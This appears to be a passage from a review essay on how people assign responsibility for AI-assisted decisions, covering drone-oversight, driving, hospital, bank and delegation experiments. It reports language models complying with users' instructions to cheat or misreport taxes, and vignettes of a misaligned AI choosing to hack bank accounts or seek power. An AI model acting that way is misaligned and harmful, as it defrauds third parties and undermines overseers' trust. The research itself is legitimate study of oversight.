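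A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe. One group could choose from all six actions, and the other groups from four, two or one. In the first nine flights, the AI never greyed out the right action, so participants with a single option could save the drone by pressing the only available button.

These participants saved the most drones and decided fastest. They also felt least responsible when a drone crashed, and were less inclined to think they had caused the crash or could have foreseen it. Accuracy, speed and felt responsibility did not differ significantly among participants with two, four or six options. All the groups held the AI's developer about equally responsible. It is unclear whether the number of options affected ratings of the AI itself, because the paper's abstract reports no change but its results include a difference between one option and six.

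A company can therefore make its drones safer by taking away the overseer's choices, but she may then stop feeling responsible for the drones, and that sense of responsibility may be why the law required an overseer. Faas and colleagues suggest that designers remove bad options as long as a real choice remains. Their results make this compromise less attractive, because participants with two options felt as responsible as those with six but were not significantly more accurate. Safety improved only when the AI left them no choice.

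*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports other drawbacks of restricting participants' options. After the first flight, participants with one option rated their autonomy at 4.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, and those with six options rated theirs at 4.8. After the ninth, the ratings were 4.2 and about 5. Participants with one option also came to find the work less meaningful, though not less fun. Among those who had a choice, each extra point of felt autonomy was associated with about five percentage points more correct decisions. This does not show that autonomy improves decisions, because participants saw after every flight whether they had saved the drone, and success may have made them feel more autonomous.

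Participants rated their responsibility for a crash only once, after a tenth flight that ended in a crash whatever they did. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's difference in probability, calculated from the real equations, would therefore be 0 for every participant. Yet participants with several options felt more responsible than those with one. Their feelings depended on what they believed they could have done, as did the score of the overseer whose abort button the company had secretly disconnected. So a company could make overseers feel responsible by offering them useless options. Faas and colleagues call these pseudo-choices and think offering them should not satisfy laws such as the EU's AI Act.

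The experiment supports Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's view that reducing risk and finding someone responsible are separate tasks, since overseers felt least responsible in the safest arrangement. But this result depended on an AI that was always right. The regression results suggest that in the ninth flight roughly 60% of participants with more than one option chose correctly, so a system that offered one option and was right 70% of the time would still have done better. However, the participants were amateurs and no real drone was at risk. A trained overseer might do much better, but would also need a way to stop a wrong recommendation. Participants could reject every action on the screen, but doing so did not save the drone, and they did it in at most about 3% of decisions.

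Faas and colleagues varied people's options and measured how responsible they felt. To find out whether responsibility makes people exercise control, researchers would have to vary responsibility and measure how people use their options. They could give every overseer the same working abort button, let the AI make mistakes, and tell half the overseers, chosen at random, that they will have to explain any crash to the people affected. If accountability motivates control, this half should catch more of the mistakes without aborting many more safe landings.

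### Drivers who accept responsibility

People can accept responsibility for a machine and still not be ready to intervene. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* (2024) describes research on what leads drivers to take back control of a self-driving car. The more people trusted the car, the less likely they were to stay aware enough to take over if something went wrong. Respondents generally accepted that they were responsible when operating such a car, but their sense of agency, meaning how far they felt they were the ones acting, had no significant effect on whether they intended to take over in an emergency.

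This is evidence against relying on a manufacturer's statement that the driver is always responsible. It fits better with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's demand for people who are really able and motivated to prevent harm. The evidence is limited, though, because it concerns only what drivers intended to do. A driver may intend to take over but react too late, or may grab the wheel in fright without having intended to.

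*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a simulator study, put 24 drivers on a virtual rural road at a fixed 50 km/h with automation that sometimes failed without warning. In one mode the driver and the automation steered together through the same wheel, and in the other they traded control. The researchers compared the driving records with the drivers' answers to questionnaires completed afterwards. In a larger version, researchers could tell some drivers, chosen at random, that they would be liable for a crash, and then time how quickly drivers corrected the steering.

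People sometimes also take control that nobody gave them. Faas and colleagues cite a case study by Strich and others of loan officers whose main job was to enter information into an AI system and tell applicants what it had decided. The officers started manipulating the information to influence the decisions. As Douer and Meyer would expect, formal authority was a poor guide to their control, though here the officers had more influence than their role gave them. This is hard to count as better oversight, because a bank that later reviews such a decision will find false information in its records.

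### Giving a machine rules or only a goal

Overseers come late in the process. The people who set a machine's goals usually have more control over it, and they may use that control to avoid thinking about what the machine will do. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a game in which participants could earn more by cheating. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting a 6 every time earned the maximum of 60 cents.

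In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves and others instructed a simple program to do it. One group of delegators wrote a rule for each possible roll, such as "if 3, report 3". Another chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from. The last group set a seven-position dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were fully honest |
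|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By writing rules | about 75% |
| By choosing training examples | about 50% |
| By setting a goal on a dial | about 15% |

In a second study of 801 people, those in the delegation groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

Part of the drop may come from how the researchers counted honest people. Only one of the dial's seven positions was fully honest, so people who set it at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. But when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest, their main findings held.

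In Köbis and colleagues' experiments, every delegator could have made the program honest, but they cheated more when they could get a false report without having to specify one. A drone company could put its managers in a similar position by giving them a dial that moves from "safety" towards "deliveries". They might never have to write that a drone can land when there is a 10% chance of a hidden child. The results are therefore a reason to prefer explicit limits, such as the maximum acceptable risk in Geisslinger and colleagues' planner, over adjustable weights whose effects are hard to predict. They also suggest that naming a responsible manager is not enough if the controls let him avoid knowing what he has asked for.

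Delegating to a machine can also remove a person who might have refused. In a third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, and 975 other people and several language models carried them out. Participants asked people and machines for about the same amount of cheating. In a fourth study, participants instructed human and machine agents to report earnings subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They intended machines to declare slightly less of the income than people, 82.9% compared with 85.0%.

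Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25–40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though they were paid to comply. In the die task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. In the tax task, the models complied with about 60% of such instructions. The most effective remedy was to end the user's instructions with a sentence explicitly forbidding the false report. General reminders about honesty worked less well. All four models are now old, so these percentages may not hold for current ones. The human refusals, however, support the expectation, described by Earp and colleagues, that a subordinate will not carry out an unethical order.

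The sums were tiny, and the die game had no identifiable victim. A better test for safety would let participants earn more by exposing another person to a small risk, and require some of them to justify their settings to that person. Researchers could then see whether the participants who had to justify their settings chose safer ones, checked what the machine did and corrected it.

### A nurse, her hospital and a fatal mistake

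Even if responsibility rarely makes people exercise control, those who had control might still be blamed. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two experiments on this question, with 780 participants in total. The experiments used a story in which a hospital's AI system for deciding how urgently patients need treatment gives one patient the wrong priority, and the patient dies. Participants judged the responsibility of the AI system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

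In the first experiment, 260 people read that the nurse had to authorise each decision, could intervene when necessary, or had no part in decisions once the system was running. They rated her responsibility about the same in the first two versions, but the third differed from both by at least 1.39 standard deviations. Ratings of the IT staff and the board also differed between the third version and the other two, by at least 0.73 standard deviations, while the AI's rating hardly changed.

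These participants did not put great weight on whether a person is in the loop (must approve each decision) or on the loop (may intervene), a distinction that matters greatly to lawyers and regulators. For the drone, they would probably blame an overseer who approved the landing about as much as one who failed to abort it. Douer and Meyer's measure also gives both overseers the same share of responsibility. But a nurse who must approve every decision always has a moment to think, whereas one who may intervene must first notice that something is wrong.

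The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions. Tracking means that the system responds to relevant human reasons, and tracing means that its behaviour leads back to someone who understands it. This affected how people rated the IT staff and the board, but explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings for the IT staff and 3% for the board. It had no detectable effect on the nurse's rating.

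The result partly supports the theory of meaningful human control, since people do look further up the organisation for someone to blame when a system is badly designed. But they blame the nurse no less, as one would expect from Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone. The experiment varied tracking and tracing together, so it cannot show which mattered. Researchers could vary them separately, and could also give the nurse either three seconds or three minutes to check. If blame follows control, people should blame her less when she has only three seconds.

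Research at TU Delft found a similar problem on the road in 2022. The university's *Drivers of automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that people blame drivers of partly automated cars for crashes that the drivers cannot reasonably avoid. Participants blamed drivers more if they were distracted, according to the British Psychological Society. The researchers think participants should have blamed these drivers less, because automation makes people less vigilant and distraction is to be expected. They call the difference between the blame a driver gets and the blame she deserves a "culpability gap". Their argument for less blame is more convincing for a driver whose mind wanders after an hour of watching an empty road than for one who chooses to look for a phone on the floor.

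### People paired with AI

The nurse's story left open whether people would blame a human colleague of hers in the same way. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI partners. In the first study, 302 people imagined assessing loan applications at a bank with either a colleague or an AI system. They then learned that an audit had found their team responsible for discriminating against applicants. They were not told which partner had made the mistake.

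Participants divided responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant they were responsible themselves. Those paired with a colleague rated themselves at 41 on average, and those paired with an AI at 48. In three further studies, which brought the total to 1,801 participants, the difference was larger, at about 9 to 14 points. It appeared for both a serious offence and a mere filing error, and also when participants judged someone else's team.

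Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI as less free to choose. In the second study, participants also rated how autonomous each partner was, and these ratings statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which responsibility rose. Beliefs about the AI's mental abilities did not explain the effect in a later study, nor did feeling that AI threatened one's worth as an employee.

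People may assign responsibility to whoever seems to have had a choice. That would explain both this result and the apparently contradictory one from the drone experiment, in which an AI's help made people feel less responsible. In the bank case, participants assumed that the human could have overruled the machine, whereas the drone overseers who had only one option could see that the AI had already decided.

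People apply something like the control condition, but they may misjudge who had control. Someone who hears that "a human and an AI" approved a landing may assume that the overseer was free to refuse. If she had less than three seconds to look, that assumption makes her a moral crumple zone. Nyilasy and colleagues warn that employees may take on too much blame, but also see a benefit in somebody accepting responsibility.

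The scale forced participants to divide responsibility between two partners, so they could not assign any to the bank that set the workload or to the firm that sold the AI. In the first study, people paired with an AI still attributed slightly more than half the responsibility to it. A fairer test would let participants rate each party separately, and would describe exactly what the human saw, how long she had and whether her refusal would have stopped the loan. It could also record whether people who accept more blame report the next error sooner.

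### Misuse and misalignment

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) specifies exactly who did what, which nobody knew in the bank scenario. In its stories, a person and an AI system are involved in hacking bank accounts. In some, the person tells the AI to hack them, which is misuse. In others, the AI is misaligned. It either chooses hacking by itself when the person only asks it to make money, or hacks the accounts to gain power. In another study, the researchers reversed the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and the person did the hacking. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100.

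| What happened | Person as cause | AI as cause | Blame for person | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person orders hacking, AI does it | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Person asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| AI orders hacking, person does it | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, person chooses hacking | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

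When only one party chose to break the law, participants mostly blamed that party, whether it was human or machine. When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, participants blamed the person more, whichever role the person had. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less autonomous, and Nyilasy and colleagues suggest something similar.

In the two stories where one party orders the hacking, participants thought the losses depended about equally on the person and the AI, since removing either would have made the losses about equally unlikely. A blame formula based only on how much each party changed the probability of the losses would therefore rate both about the same. But when the person gave the order, participants gave the person 87 for blame and the AI 47. They also considered who was acting under whose instructions, as Nyholm does. This mismatch does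 not make the formula wrong, since public opinion may be unfair, but a court that used the formula would have to explain why it left out the chain of command.

Carro and Lagnado then added a developer who had ignored a worrying safety test result or failed to run a test. Participants held the developer strongly responsible in both cases. Ratings of the user fell, most clearly when he had only asked for money, while ratings of the AI hardly changed. This is encouraging for laws that hold companies responsible, because people readily see a developer as a cause even though its decision came long before the harm.

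More worryingly, the user who had only asked for money got lower ratings when the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. His causal rating fell from 51 to 25 and his blame rating from 50 to 28, although he had done the same thing. Chockler and Halpern's score can also change when engineers redraw a causal model of the same machine. A lawyer could exploit this by describing a system in as many parts as possible.

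The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two groups were recruited for different studies. The people who read about two components were 45 years old on average, and those in the earlier study were 38. Randomly assigning people to the two descriptions would settle whether the wording made the difference. The researchers could also vary whether the user was able to stop the AI once it had started. That would separate the effect of being able to stop a machine from the effect of having chosen what it does, which these stories mostly don't do. They could also ask mock juries to award damages.

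Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found less difference between people and machines. Participants blamed whichever party broke a norm, regardless of whether it was a human or a machine. Blaming one party more also led them to blame the other less. The disagreement may depend on how autonomous the machine seems, since Meier and colleagues conclude that people hold machines to human standards when they perceive them as autonomous. If so, a company that advertises its autopilot as a "pilot" might shift some blame from the autopilot's overseers to the machine, which cannot pay compensation.

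### How AI agents divide credit and blame

Machines increasingly make decisions together, and an investigator might later ask them which of them was responsible. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 800 agents based on the language model Llama-3.3-70B with those of 764 people who had done the same task.

The players foraged for food at one of nine locations. Locations further out had more food but a higher risk of being caught by a predator. After 120 rounds alone, each player had 60 rounds with a partner. Both chose a location, and the pair went to the midpoint between them and shared the gain or loss equally. Each player then divided the credit for a success or the blame for a capture between themselves and their partner. The researchers gave the agents cautious, neutral or risky personalities so that partners would often disagree.

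Both people and agents claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, by an average of 0.081 for people and 0.031 for agents on a scale from 0 to 1. Both also took more responsibility when they had made the riskier choice. For people, this link between risk and responsibility was stronger after a capture (a slope of 0.066) than after a success (0.042). For agents it was weaker after a capture (0.036) than after a success (0.049), so they distinguished less between the partner who had pushed for the risk and the cautious one when something went wrong.

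The agents' statements about responsibility also revealed little about their behaviour. People who gave more weight to their partner's interests tended to divide credit and blame less selfishly. This link was weaker among the agents, and it disappeared once the researchers controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were. Agents and people both moved towards their partners' preferred level of risk, but only people responded to each other's moves from one round to the next.

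These findings support the position in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that responsibility should stay with people, at least to the extent that accepting blame is no sign that an agent will act differently. They also give Hu and colleagues' investigators a reason to rely on logs of what agents did rather than on the agents' explanations. However, the findings come from one fairly old model, and the assigned personalities may have made its choices unusually rigid. Researchers could repeat the task with newer models and with pairs made up of a person and an agent. They could then check whether an agent that accepts the blame for a capture chooses a safer location in the next round, and whether its human partner starts leaving the decision to it.
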